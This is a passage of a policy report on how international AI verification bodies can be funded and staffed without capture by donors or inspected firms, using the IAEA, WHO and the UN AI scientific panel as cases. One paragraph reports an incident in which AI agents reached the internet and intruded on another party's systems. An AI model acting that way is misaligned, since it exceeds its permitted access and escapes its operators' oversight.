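# How International AI Oversight Bodies Can Gain Technical Capacity Without Being Captured by Their Donors

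## How international bodies are paid and what capture means

International oversight bodies are organisations that states create, usually by treaty, to set common rules or to check whether members follow them. Much of the money, specialist staff, equipment and information they need comes from the states and industries they oversee. This overlap would be unusually large for artificial intelligence (AI), because a few companies in a few countries train the most capable models, employ many of the people who know how to test them, and control much of the computing power that testing needs. A body that depends on those it inspects for these resources may come to share their views, or may be unable to carry out inspections if they withdraw their support. No international body yet verifies compliance with AI rules, so lessons have to come from other fields.

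This report draws mostly on three bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material to confirm that states do not divert it to weapons. It is governed by a General Conference of all members and a 35-member Board of Governors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, conducts inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and answers to a conference of all its members and an Executive Council that they elect. The World Health Organization (WHO), in Geneva, coordinates health policy and collects reports of disease outbreaks. It is governed by a World Health Assembly, in which each state has one vote, and a smaller Executive Board. In all three, a director general leads the permanent staff, called the secretariat. WHO is not an inspectorate, so its experience is more useful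 for questions of funding than of verification.

### Dues, gifts and loans

Assessed contributions, or dues, are payments a state must make as a member. The US Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* describes them as a legal obligation that a country accepts when it joins. Voluntary contributions are whatever a donor chooses to give beyond any dues. The IAEA calls voluntary contributions outside its regular budget extrabudgetary contributions.

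Donors can attach conditions to voluntary contributions, usually by earmarking the money for a named purpose. WHO groups its voluntary contributions by how restricted they are. It can spend core contributions as it likes and has some flexibility with thematic ones, but it must spend specified contributions, by far the largest group, on a particular programme within a set time. Donors also give in kind, providing staff, equipment, premises or services instead of cash.

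Voluntary and compulsory funding overlap in practice. The IAEA has a Technical Cooperation Fund for helping members use nuclear technology, and its Board gives each state a target based on the state's share of the dues. Payment is voluntary, but since 1997 the secretariat has considered a state's payment record when it allocates projects. Mayhew and Kirsten, in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, call the result "assessed voluntary contributions". They report a stricter rule for safeguards inspections, which the regular budget must fund, although donors may pay for research and training that support them. For nuclear security, meaning protection against theft and sabotage, members considered compulsory funding in 2002 but chose a voluntary fund without targets. In the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), EU governments still complained that this work relies too heavily on money from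 outside the regular budget.

### One budget, from proposal to payment

The IAEA plans its spending two years at a time. Early in the year before a new budget period, the director general submits a draft to the members. They negotiate it in a working group with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and then in a committee that meets in May. In June the Board recommends a budget to the General Conference, which approves it, typically in September, or returns it with comments. The Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2021) notes that the Board and the General Conference each need a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. A little over a third of the voters can therefore block a budget, though no single state can veto it.

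For 2026–27 the IAEA's secretariat proposed zero real growth, a budget that rises only with prices. Members agreed instead on zero nominal growth, which keeps the budget at the same number of euros. According to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the change took out 3.8% a year, or €51.0 million over the two years. The loss is roughly €17 million in 2026 and €34 million in 2027, because by then the budget has missed two years of price rises. The regular budget for 2026 came to €442.1 million, and nuclear verification takes 39% of its operating part.

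The same plan lists a further €187.6 million of activities and investments for 2026 as "unfunded", meaning that the agency intends to carry them out if donors pay. A vote to hold down dues therefore also affects who chooses the work, because the secretariat must drop whatever members don't finance together, pay for it through savings or offer it to donors. The nuclear-policy specialists John Carlson and John Tilemann argue in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* that some governments have insisted on lean regular budgets and then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital.

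Once the Conference has approved the budget and each state's share, the director general sends every member a letter requesting payment. Under the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), payment is due within thirty days of that letter or on the first day of the financial year, whichever is later. A state that falls more than two years behind can lose its vote. An approved budget does not guarantee that the money will arrive, as the agency's payment crisis of 2026 showed.

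### How members share the bill

A scale of assessments sets the percentage of the dues that each member pays. The IAEA derives its scale from the UN's, which starts from capacity to pay. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) takes each state's share of the members' combined national income, averaged over several years, and makes allowance for debt. States with below-average income per head then get a discount equal to 80% of the percentage by which they fall below the average, so a state at half the average pays 40% less. Richer members cover the difference. No state pays less than 0.001% or more than 22% of the total.

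The "example body" is an invented AI verification body with 200 staff and a budget of €100 million a year, so each percentage point of the budget is €1 million. To keep the steps easy to follow, it has only five members for now, A to E. D and E each have half the average income per head, and the ceiling is 30%.

| Member | Share of combined income | After relief for low income | After the 30% ceiling |
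|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 44% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 22% | 27.5% |
| C | 20% | 22% | 27.5% |
| D | 10% | 6% | 7.5% |
| E | 10% | 6% | 7.5% |

The relief saves D and E €4 million each, and A, B and C each pay a tenth more to cover it. The ceiling then saves A €14 million and raises every other member's bill by a quarter, including those of D and E, the two poor members.

The UN gives its richest member a discount, partly for political reasons. A Yugoslav delegate recounted the history in the UN General Assembly's *Fifth Committee, 1531st Meeting* (1972). At the Assembly's first session, the formula put the United States' share at nearly half the budget. The United States objected that no member should pay more than 25%, and the compromise was 39.89%. Later decisions lowered the ceiling in steps. The present ceiling of 22% dates from December 2000. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments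 for the apportionment of the expenses* (2001) records that the United States made a one-off payment at that time to soften the increase for other members.

The Yugoslav delegate called the ceiling a negation of capacity to pay, and the arithmetic makes that hard to dispute. The Committee on Contributions of the United Nations (2024) calculated that the ceiling shifted 3.283 percentage points and benefited only one country. The case for the ceiling is about independence. During the debate that led to the 22% figure, one delegate told the United Nations budget committee that financial dependence on a single state was unhealthy. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Must Increase Diplomatic Pressure to Change the United Nations Scale* (2019), which argues for lower American dues, adds the self-interested but not obviously wrong argument that members who pay little have less reason to watch the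 spending.

A ceiling on each country's share still allows two countries together to pay a large part of the budget. China's UN share rose by 4.75 points to 20.004% for 2025–27, which The Japan Times (2024) attributed to its economic growth. The IAEA sets its top payer's base rate at 25% instead of the UN's 22% and multiplies most other UN shares by about 0.96 so that the total is 100%. Carlson and Tilemann put the combined American and Chinese share of the agency's budget at 45%. An AI body that used the same formula would get more than two-fifths of its dues from the two countries where the leading AI developers are based.

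### Dependence, influence and capture

Some cases in which a donor gets its way are healthy, and some of the worrying ones involve no pressure. People often call all of these cases "capture," which makes the term too loose to be useful.

Suppose the example body runs all its model tests in a data centre that belongs to member A. If A withdraws access, testing stops. Donor dependence means that a body cannot do its core work if one supplier withdraws, though its findings may still be sound.

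Suppose A thinks the body spends too little on testing whether models can help someone build a biological weapon. A's delegates argue the point in the budget committee, circulate their evidence and win the vote. This influence is legitimate because the other members could hear the case and reject it.

A body is captured when its decisions shift lastingly away from its mandate and towards the interests of a party that supplies its resources or that it oversees. Suppose a third of a body's technical staff are on loan from the government of country A. Inspectors propose a follow-up visit to a company in A four years in a row, and each year a manager finds a reason to postpone it, while similar companies in countries B and C are visited. One postponement would prove little, but the repeated postponements would suggest capture, even if nobody told the manager to delay.

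An observer can find dependence in a body's accounts and contracts, but capture is much harder to establish because the observer has to know what the body would have decided if the supplier's interests had played no part. Much of the evidence from existing institutions therefore shows dependence or shifted priorities, and concluding that a body was captured requires further argument.

### Why control can slip

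Political scientists often describe international organisations with principal–agent theory. Member states, the principals, delegate work to a secretariat, their agent, because it can do things they cannot easily do alone, such as pooling information from every country. The agent then knows more than any one principal and may pursue aims of its own, so the principals try to control it by tying money to results, getting their own information, or watching it more closely.

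An international body is an agent with many principals, its member governments. Sridhar and Woods (2013) point out in *Trojan Multilateralism* that if one government could set the secretariat's incentives alone, the others would have little reason to take part. This is why members owe their dues whether or not they like the body's performance. The rule protects the body from pressure by any one member, but it also makes it harder to discipline a body that performs badly.

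In a classic 1971 statement of regulatory capture theory, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A firm has much more at stake in a rule than any one member of the public does, so it puts more effort into influencing the rule. It also holds information the regulator needs, and officials who hope to work in the industry have a reason to stay on good terms with it. None of this requires bribery, and the officials may sincerely believe that the firm's view is the expert view.

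International oversight combines the two problems, because one state can be a principal, a supplier and an inspected party at the same time. This overlap is written into the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute. In the text reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology for seats on the next one. There are good reasons for this, since those states have the expertise and an agency without them would have had little to oversee. But it also makes technical leadership a route to authority over the inspectorate, and the same would probably happen in an AI body that the leading AI states agreed to join.

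### Steering from within

Sridhar and Woods apply principal–agent theory to global health and argue that donors are bringing a new degree of control into old institutions. They start with the success of "vertical" funds such as the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and GAVI, which pays for vaccines. These funds have narrow goals, rely on voluntary contributions and have boards on which donors sit beside other interested groups. Donors liked this model and reproduced much of it inside WHO and the World Bank by giving them earmarked money. Sridhar and Woods call this "Trojan multilateralism" because the funding looks multilateral but supports a donor's own programme.

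Sridhar and Woods's best evidence compares how WHO spent its two kinds of money in 2008–09, when voluntary funds made up over three-quarters of its budget. WHO spent 25% of its regular budget, which members control together, on infectious diseases and 8% on non-communicable ones such as cancer and heart disease. It spent 60% of the voluntary money on infectious diseases and 3.9% on non-communicable ones. Sridhar and Woods judge that the regular budget roughly matched the global burden of disease.

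This shows that earmarked money followed different priorities. It does not show that donors distorted WHO's technical judgements, or that the neglected programmes would have had more without those donors' money. The World Bank is a more troubling case. The International Development Association, its fund for the poorest countries, depends on periodic donations and accounted for only about a quarter of the lending that Sridhar and Woods considered. Yet the United States influenced decisions well outside the fund by threatening to withhold its donations. It demanded changes across the whole Bank, including a promise in the late 1970s not to lend to Vietnam.

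Sridhar and Woods do not conclude that donors had taken over WHO. Its management still knew more than any single government because it gathered information from many of them, and its director-general still appointed the expert panels. Its six regional offices, with elected directors, were hard for anyone to monitor. An AI verification body could not count on the same protection, because its inspectors would begin by knowing less about a model than the company that trained it.

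There is a serious argument, though, that donors should have some control. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes a "participation" model of accountability, in which the people affected by power may judge those who wield it, from a "delegation" model, in which that right belongs to those who entrusted the power. Under the delegation model, a government that provides public money is entitled to ask how it was used, and a secretariat's resentment of the question is not an admirable form of independence. Closer donor scrutiny can also bring gains. When Britain's aid ministry reviewed 43 organisations in 2011, it rated only two "strong" on transparency and accountability, both of them global funds, and faulted WHO for having no formal disclosure policy.

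The reply works for spending but much less well for findings. In Grant and Keohane's delegation model, those who give an agent its powers have the right to hold it to account, and an international body gets its powers from its whole membership, not from the state that finances one project. A donor to a malaria programme is also seldom the party under examination, whereas a donor to an AI inspectorate easily could be. Ordinary accountability allows a donor to ask whether the inspectors spent a grant as agreed, but not to ask them to reconsider a conclusion about its own companies outside the procedure open to every member.

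### Four channels

Influence over an oversight body can come through money, people, equipment or information, and the IAEA Statute has provisions on all four. Members set the dues and approve the rules for accepting gifts. Staff may not seek or receive instructions from outside the agency, and states promise not to try to influence them. The same article requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, which leaves room for borrowed experts, and to give "due regard" to members' contributions when it recruits, though competence and integrity come first.

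States may also offer the agency services, equipment and facilities. The Statute bars donors of nuclear material from choosing the project that uses it, but donors of earmarked cash face no such restriction.

The wording on information is the weakest, since each member "should" provide what it judges would be helpful. Separate safeguards agreements impose firmer duties. Suppliers sometimes reconsider whether to share. In 2007, as Sridhar and Woods recount, Indonesia's health minister protested that developing countries were giving bird flu samples to WHO's partner laboratories but would probably be unable to obtain the resulting vaccines. If such countries had withheld their viruses, the world's monitoring of influenza would have suffered. An AI developer would be in a stronger position than Indonesia was, because nobody else can supply a company's unreleased model, whereas a laboratory may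 find a related virus in a neighbouring country.

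## What money, staff and independence AI bodies have now

No international body can inspect an AI developer, demand access to a model or rule on whether a state has kept an AI agreement. Existing bodies write scientific reports, compare testing methods, publish principles and standards, or bring governments and companies together to talk. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the institutions needed to independently assess AI's capabilities and risks "remain embryonic". Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

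The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which wrote that report, only reviews published research, so its findings have much smaller consequences than an inspector's would. Even so, within a few months of its first meeting it faced disputes over who pays for it, who staffs it and who employs its members.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing research on non-military AI in one report a year, plus shorter "thematic briefs" when they see a need. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. The resolution gives them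 no power to test a model or to require information from anyone. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, it will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI Panel, according to Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recounts that developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative guidance over the Panel and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. There was much wider agreement on keeping the Panel independent of technology companies.

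This arrangement gives governments less control over the AI panel's text than they have at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. It also lets the AI panel work faster. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, whereas the AI panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. But the negotiators could not agree on detailed operating principles, and Oweke notes that their resolution included no process for establishing rules of procedure. So the members had to work out many of their methods while writing the report.

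Governments still influence the Panel. The Assembly appoints its members from a list that the Secretary-General proposes, and under the resolution it may reconsider the Panel's terms in 2027. Most of the known donors are also governments.

### Existing resources and four donors

The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide the Panel's secretariat "within existing resources and mandates", which in UN budgeting means without new money. It also encouraged states, companies, financial institutions and foundations to make voluntary contributions, without excluding AI developers, on the condition that the contributions "are made public".

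In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented his 40 nominees to the Panel. A journalist pointed out that the UN was about to run out of money and asked how it would support the Panel. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres replied that he was sure there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" and that he expected members to pay their dues. His expectation about dues was optimistic, since the follow-up question was whether the United States would pay.

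By July the Panel had four named donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund created by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. In the preliminary report, the secretariat thanked them for financial and in-kind contributions without which the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". Acknowledgements often exaggerate, but if this one is accurate, the UN's existing resources were not enough for the Panel's core work, and it relied on donations for the rest.

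The list does not show whether the Panel depends on any single donor. The report gives no amounts, does not separate cash from help in kind and mentions no conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gifts came to €2 million. If each donor gave €500,000, the Panel could lose one and perhaps get by with fewer meetings. If one gave €1.7 million and the others €100,000 each, losing the largest would probably stop the work. The published list would look the same in both cases. The sums may also matter far more to the Panel than to its donors. Omidyar Network (2026), for example, recorded assets of about $413 million at the end of 2025.

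The Panel's work already includes raising money. On 19 June its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly. According to the machine-made record in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio described an in-person meeting in Madrid in April as crucial to the report and asked states to keep funding such meetings. Spain is one of the four donors, but the list doesn't show whether its contribution paid for the Madrid meeting. The request was harmless enough, but it meant that Bengio was reporting findings to the same governments he was asking to fund the next ones.

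### Where the secretariat sits

The preliminary report names 21 people in the secretariat. Nine, including the coordinator, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill, come from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and two of them work on "Fundraising & Logistics". Three editors come from the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm. The other nine are rapporteurs, who usually record and summarise discussions. They come from five UN bodies, including the cultural agency UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The list doesn't show how much of their time these people gave to the Panel.

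According to Oweke, member states did not want to place the secretariat in the digital office. They wanted to draw on the wider group of UN agencies that work on AI, and to limit the UN's role to administrative and logistical help. He says this is because UN entities compete for shrinking donor funds, and some lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at the expense of others. An office that has its own views on AI policy, coordinates support for the Panel and raises money for the Panel could gain from a report that recommends more of what the office does.

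Some rules protect against this. The three editors answer to the Panel on the content of their drafts and to their university only on administrative matters. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. These rules are sensible, but the note about reporting lines covers only the editors, not the rapporteurs, who remain employees of agencies with their own AI programmes.

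### Members who work for the companies

Four of the Panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, by Oweke's count. The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. This limits any one company but not the industry, since 20 companies with two employees each could in principle fill the Panel. The nationality limit does not cap the number of members from American companies either. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* identifies the two Americans as a professor at the University of Minnesota and a retired professor from the University of Colorado, so the four who work for American companies must hold other nationalities.

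There is a good case for including some members from industry, because companies hold much of the knowledge about advanced models and a panel without it would make avoidable mistakes. Four members cannot outvote the other 36, but they could have more influence in a small group. The Panel divided its work among seven working groups, which would average between five and six members if everyone joined only one, so four members from industry would be a majority in a group that size. Bengio told the Assembly that all members could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings, which makes it harder for a small group to add something without the rest noticing.

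The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and to keep doing so once appointed. It does not name a reviewer for these declarations, define when a member must stay out of a discussion, or require anyone to publish the declarations. The members have also promised, as UN experts on mission, not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This promise would stop a member from following an employer's order, but not from acting on what they already know the employer would prefer.

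At the June briefing, the European Union asked what safeguards the Panel used in practice, given that "many members" had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa listed ongoing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff and strict limits on who could see documents or attend meetings. She added that members raised concerns about undue influence with one another. The UN Transcripts record of her answer includes no rule on when a member must withdraw.

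Confidentiality protects members from pressure by governments or companies during drafting. It also prevents outsiders from finding out whether a member with an interest in a topic softened the text. Publishing members' declarations of interest, and a record of who withdrew from what, would help outsiders judge this without opening the meetings.

### The Umeå proposals

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not yet shown it was independent. Their paper, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), objected that readers could not check the Panel's independence because funding amounts, funding conditions and individual declarations of interest were missing. The researchers wrote that this was "not evidence of capture", and that they did not doubt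 the integrity of the prominent members whose research interests the Panel's report seemed to mirror.

They also found a weakness in the Panel's evidence. The report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do rest heavily on figures from developers or people close to them. This might be the most important criticism for a future verification body, because a panel that discloses every donation and all its members' shareholdings can still depend on the companies for its facts.

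Tucker and colleagues made five proposals, three to the Panel itself and two to member states and the UN secretariat. They asked the Panel to publish its method for weighing evidence and settling disagreements, to release meeting summaries and the submissions it receives, and to present competing scientific views where members disagree. The fourth proposal is a proper system for managing interests, with full declarations from every member, disclosure of the amounts and conditions of all gifts, and a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw. Under the fifth, donors would pay into a pooled or ring-fenced fund, so that nobody could match one government's money to one output, and a firewall would separate the scientific work from the digital office.

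Other scientific bodies already disclose or review their experts' interests. Tucker and colleagues cite the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, and WHO, which discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The UN could quickly copy any of these approaches, and a public database would do the most to answer the present doubts.

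The pooled fund would weaken the link between a donor and a topic, but if the same four donors filled it, the Panel would be as exposed as before to one of them leaving. The proposal on disagreement also needs some qualification, because the Panel had a way to show dissent. Bengio told the Assembly that each member could read the finished text and have an objection recorded, that nobody did so, and that no single member could veto the majority. But a final yes or no conveys little detail, and Ressa described the agreed text as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", which suggests that members made the compromises earlier and out of sight.

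The critics also have connections, which they disclosed. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Anyone well informed about AI governance who has no such ties would be hard to find, which is a reason to publish and manage interests instead of looking for people without any.

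### What the UN conceded in September

On 25 September 2026 the British outlet Byline Times published an investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed 2026). It reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Neither the UN nor the Panel appears to have published its own statement on the matter.

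The concession is therefore known only from one outlet's account, and it doesn't by itself show that the Panel's safeguards failed. A conflict of interest exists when an outside interest could affect someone's judgement. The resolution expects members to have some conflicts, so it requires members to disclose them. Members may have declared these ties and the Panel may have dealt with them, or nobody may have noticed them until a journalist asked. The second would be a failure of the Panel's safeguards, but outsiders can't tell which happened without public declarations.

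Two critiques argue that the Panel plays down human responsibility for AI. The Panel's first thematic brief, dated 21 September, dealt with an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents reached the internet and intruded on another party's systems. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the brief treated this mainly as misalignment, in which a system pursues something its developers did not intend, and neglected the company's failure of oversight. In July, Salvaggio (2026) had argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the Panel's definition of AI, which revises earlier wording from the OECD and the EU, obscures the role of the people who design and build the systems.

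A company would probably prefer a technical puzzle to a question about its liability, so this framing is consistent with industry influence. It is equally consistent with scientists choosing the topic because they have worried for years about losing control of AI systems. The July report also makes many points that no company would put in its publicity, including warnings that power is concentrated in a few firms and that there is no scientific guarantee AI agents will follow instructions. On the public evidence, the Panel depends on gifts and has weak conflict-of-interest rules, but capture is unproven.

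### The American objection

The Assembly adopted the Panel's terms by consensus in 2025, but it appointed the members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", the Associated Press reported. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and she criticised the "nontransparent" selection of members.

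The first objection would apply fully to an inspectorate, but it applies poorly to a panel that can only summarise research. The objection about selection deserves more attention. The UN's open call drew more than 2,600 candidates, and the three organisations that reviewed them, the ITU, UNESCO and the digital office, then supplied staff to the secretariat. This overlap probably just reflects how few UN offices know the subject, but it is not the arm's-length process that the word "independent" suggests.

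American opposition is a problem for these bodies whether or not it is justified. The preliminary report cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, while China has 15%. A scientific panel can manage without American support because the research it reads is public, but a verification body would need that support to inspect the leading American companies.

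### National institutes do the testing

Governments that want to test advanced models mostly do so through national institutes. In November 2024, ten members (Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, without China. The network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

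The institutes use the network to compare methods and run joint exercises, for example to see whether different teams get the same result from the same test. The network has no treaty and charges no dues. Each government pays for its own institute, whose staff do the testing. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the companies' agreement. These agreements are between a company and a national institute, so the network could not continue the tests if either pulled out.

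This arrangement has advantages because governments already have the staff, and can pay specialist salaries and handle secret information more easily than an international secretariat can. But countries without a strong institute must take the results on trust, often from the developer's home government. The companies' own plans don't solve this problem. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026), the two developers have called for external checks while building their own private oversight systems.

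A national institute has also supported the International AI Safety Report, a separate review of research on advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. For the 2024 interim edition, the UK Government supplied the secretariat and its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) hosted it. Ressa told the General Assembly that the UN Panel had relied on the report's synthesis of AI's capabilities and risks. Britain's money and staff have therefore contributed to the Panel's evidence, even though Britain is not on its list of donors. This indirect support is not improper, and the report's authors come from many countries, but a register of gifts to the Panel would not record it.

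### The OECD and the ITU

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that pools research and policy advice, has the longer record on AI. It adopted AI principles in 2019, tracks AI incidents, and publishes reports in which companies describe how they manage their models' risks. These reports are useful for comparing what developers promise, but the OECD does not inspect the models to verify what the companies report. Members' dues and voluntary contributions pay for the OECD's work.

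The ITU is the UN agency for telecommunications. Each member state chooses how much to contribute, and companies pay fees to join, which lets them take part in its standards committees, among other things. The ITU also runs the AI for Good summit, where its closeness to industry has attracted criticism. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI for good, with caveats* (2025), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane described how organisers asked her to change her keynote shortly before she gave it. She had already cut several passages when they objected to a slide that opposed AI for war crimes and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. They told her to remove the image or add hundreds of other logos so that it would not single out those companies.

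This is one speaker's account of one talk, and an organiser might have worried about defamation without a company prompting them. But companies don't need to apply pressure if the staff of an international body have learned to anticipate what companies will dislike.

The ITU moved closer to industry in July 2026 with its new AI for Good Global Commission. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would co-chair it with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda. The first members included Amazon's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic. Such a commission can persuade companies to fund projects or share expertise, but it would be poorly suited to deciding how to inspect them.

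### The newest proposals

Diplomacy in late 2026 has so far produced talks and plans but no funded body. In September the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Officials can run both from their existing ministries. In November the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), proposed a "Manchester Compact" that Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, beneficial use and independent checks. Independent checks would need inspectors or testers, but neither initiative has an announced budget or staff.

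Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* attributes to the Panel, and criticises, a Global AI Fund run with the UN's help. The fund responds to the cost of developing advanced AI, which is a different problem from paying for oversight.

The table sets out what each body or initiative had by early December 2026.

| Body or initiative | Mandate | Income | Staff | Access to models |
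|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Yearly report and briefs on existing research; non-military AI only | Existing UN resources; gifts from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, with no amounts in the July report | 40 experts; 21 named support staff from UN bodies | No right of access |
| Network of national institutes | Shared testing methods and joint exercises | No dues; each government funds its own institute | National employees | Through each institute's agreements with developers |
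| International AI Safety Report | Review of research on advanced AI | British government support for the 2024 secretariat | Outside experts; secretariat hosted by Britain's institute in 2024 | No right of access |
| OECD's AI work | Principles, incident tracking and publication of company reports | Members' dues and voluntary contributions | OECD secretariat | What companies choose to report |
| ITU's AI work | Technical standards, AI for Good summit and commission | State contributions and company membership fees | ITU secretariat | No right of access |
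| US–China dialogue | Talks and a channel for incidents | None announced | Government officials | None announced |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed agreement on oversight, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use | None announced | None announced | Not yet defined |

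## Deciding which skills the body must own and what they cost

Britain's proposed independent checks would involve several different jobs, from counting chips in a data centre to deciding whether a developer has broken a rule. A new body must list these jobs and choose which to do itself before it can work out how much money it needs or whose help it can safely accept.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a good starting point for the list of skills. It covers large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months. A verifier has to establish that a developer's declared uses of this computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. To check declared uses, it must confirm that the developer produced a model as reported and that the model has the required properties, such as a low score on a test of whether it helps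 people build weapons. To rule out undeclared uses, it must account for the computing time in known data centres and look for hidden ones.

### Five jobs

**Checking declared sites** is mostly physical work. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests that companies submit a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that facilities give the IAEA. Inspectors would compare the inventory with what they found. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a person walking through a data centre sees the layout, the equipment and the cables but almost nothing of what the machines are computing. They count this as an advantage, because companies and armed forces have less to fear from a visit. But inspectors could confirm that 20,000 chips are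 present and still not know what the chips had done. For that, the body would need devices that record the traffic between chips or their electricity use, and engineers who can spot tampering. Baker and colleagues warn that many of these devices have yet to be built or stress-tested.

**Testing models** takes computing power, people who can write and run evaluations, and a place where a developer will agree to bring an unreleased model. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, preferably in a third country, which the inspecting and inspected sides secure together. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips, would let the two sides run a test there without the testers seeing the model or the developer seeing the questions. If the automated result was unclear, a human assessor could examine the material and report only whether it complied. According to the UN Scientific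 Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, some states could probably break this confidentiality.

**Analysing evidence** means comparing what a developer declares with everything else the body can find out. The IAEA compares what states report, what its inspectors collect, and other material, such as news and trade data. Its in-house database of open sources, described by Krawec, gathers new items twice a day and takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day to maintain. An AI version could follow chip shipments, patents and company announcements, and would be cheap and need nobody's consent. Interviews and reports from whistleblowers would add evidence that no database contains.

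**Drawing conclusions** requires a few experienced people and no special equipment. They decide whether a discrepancy is a clerical error, a faulty meter or a violation, and they must be able to defend the decision to governments that dislike it.

**Writing test methods** is the only job a pure standards body would do. The body would need researchers and enough computing power to try out a test before telling others to use it. Baker and colleagues note that showing a model scores below a threshold is different from showing that the threshold makes anyone safer, so people who are good at running tests may not be the right people to set the threshold.

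### Own what decides a finding

A workable rule is that the body should own the skills and equipment that determine its findings or let it check a supplier's work, and may borrow anything it can both replace and test. Owning here means having control, either by employing the person or by holding the machine under terms that stop a supplier from withdrawing it during an inspection.

Suppose country A's national institute lends the example body a team to test models, including some from A's own companies. If the team also writes the questions and interprets the answers, the body can do little except sign the report. The body has a fair chance of noticing mistakes or favouritism if its own staff choose the questions, interpret the answers and rerun a tenth of the tests on other machines, leaving the borrowed team to supply only labour.

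Both conditions for borrowing matter. A body that can confirm a data centre's results still depends on the centre's owner if it has nowhere else to run its tests. If ten institutes offered the same evaluation but all kept their code secret, the body could switch between them without knowing which was any good.

| Function | Own | Borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Check declared sites | Lead inspectors; choice of sites; engineers who can detect tampering; some reference instruments | Extra inspectors; transport; standard meters that the body can calibrate |
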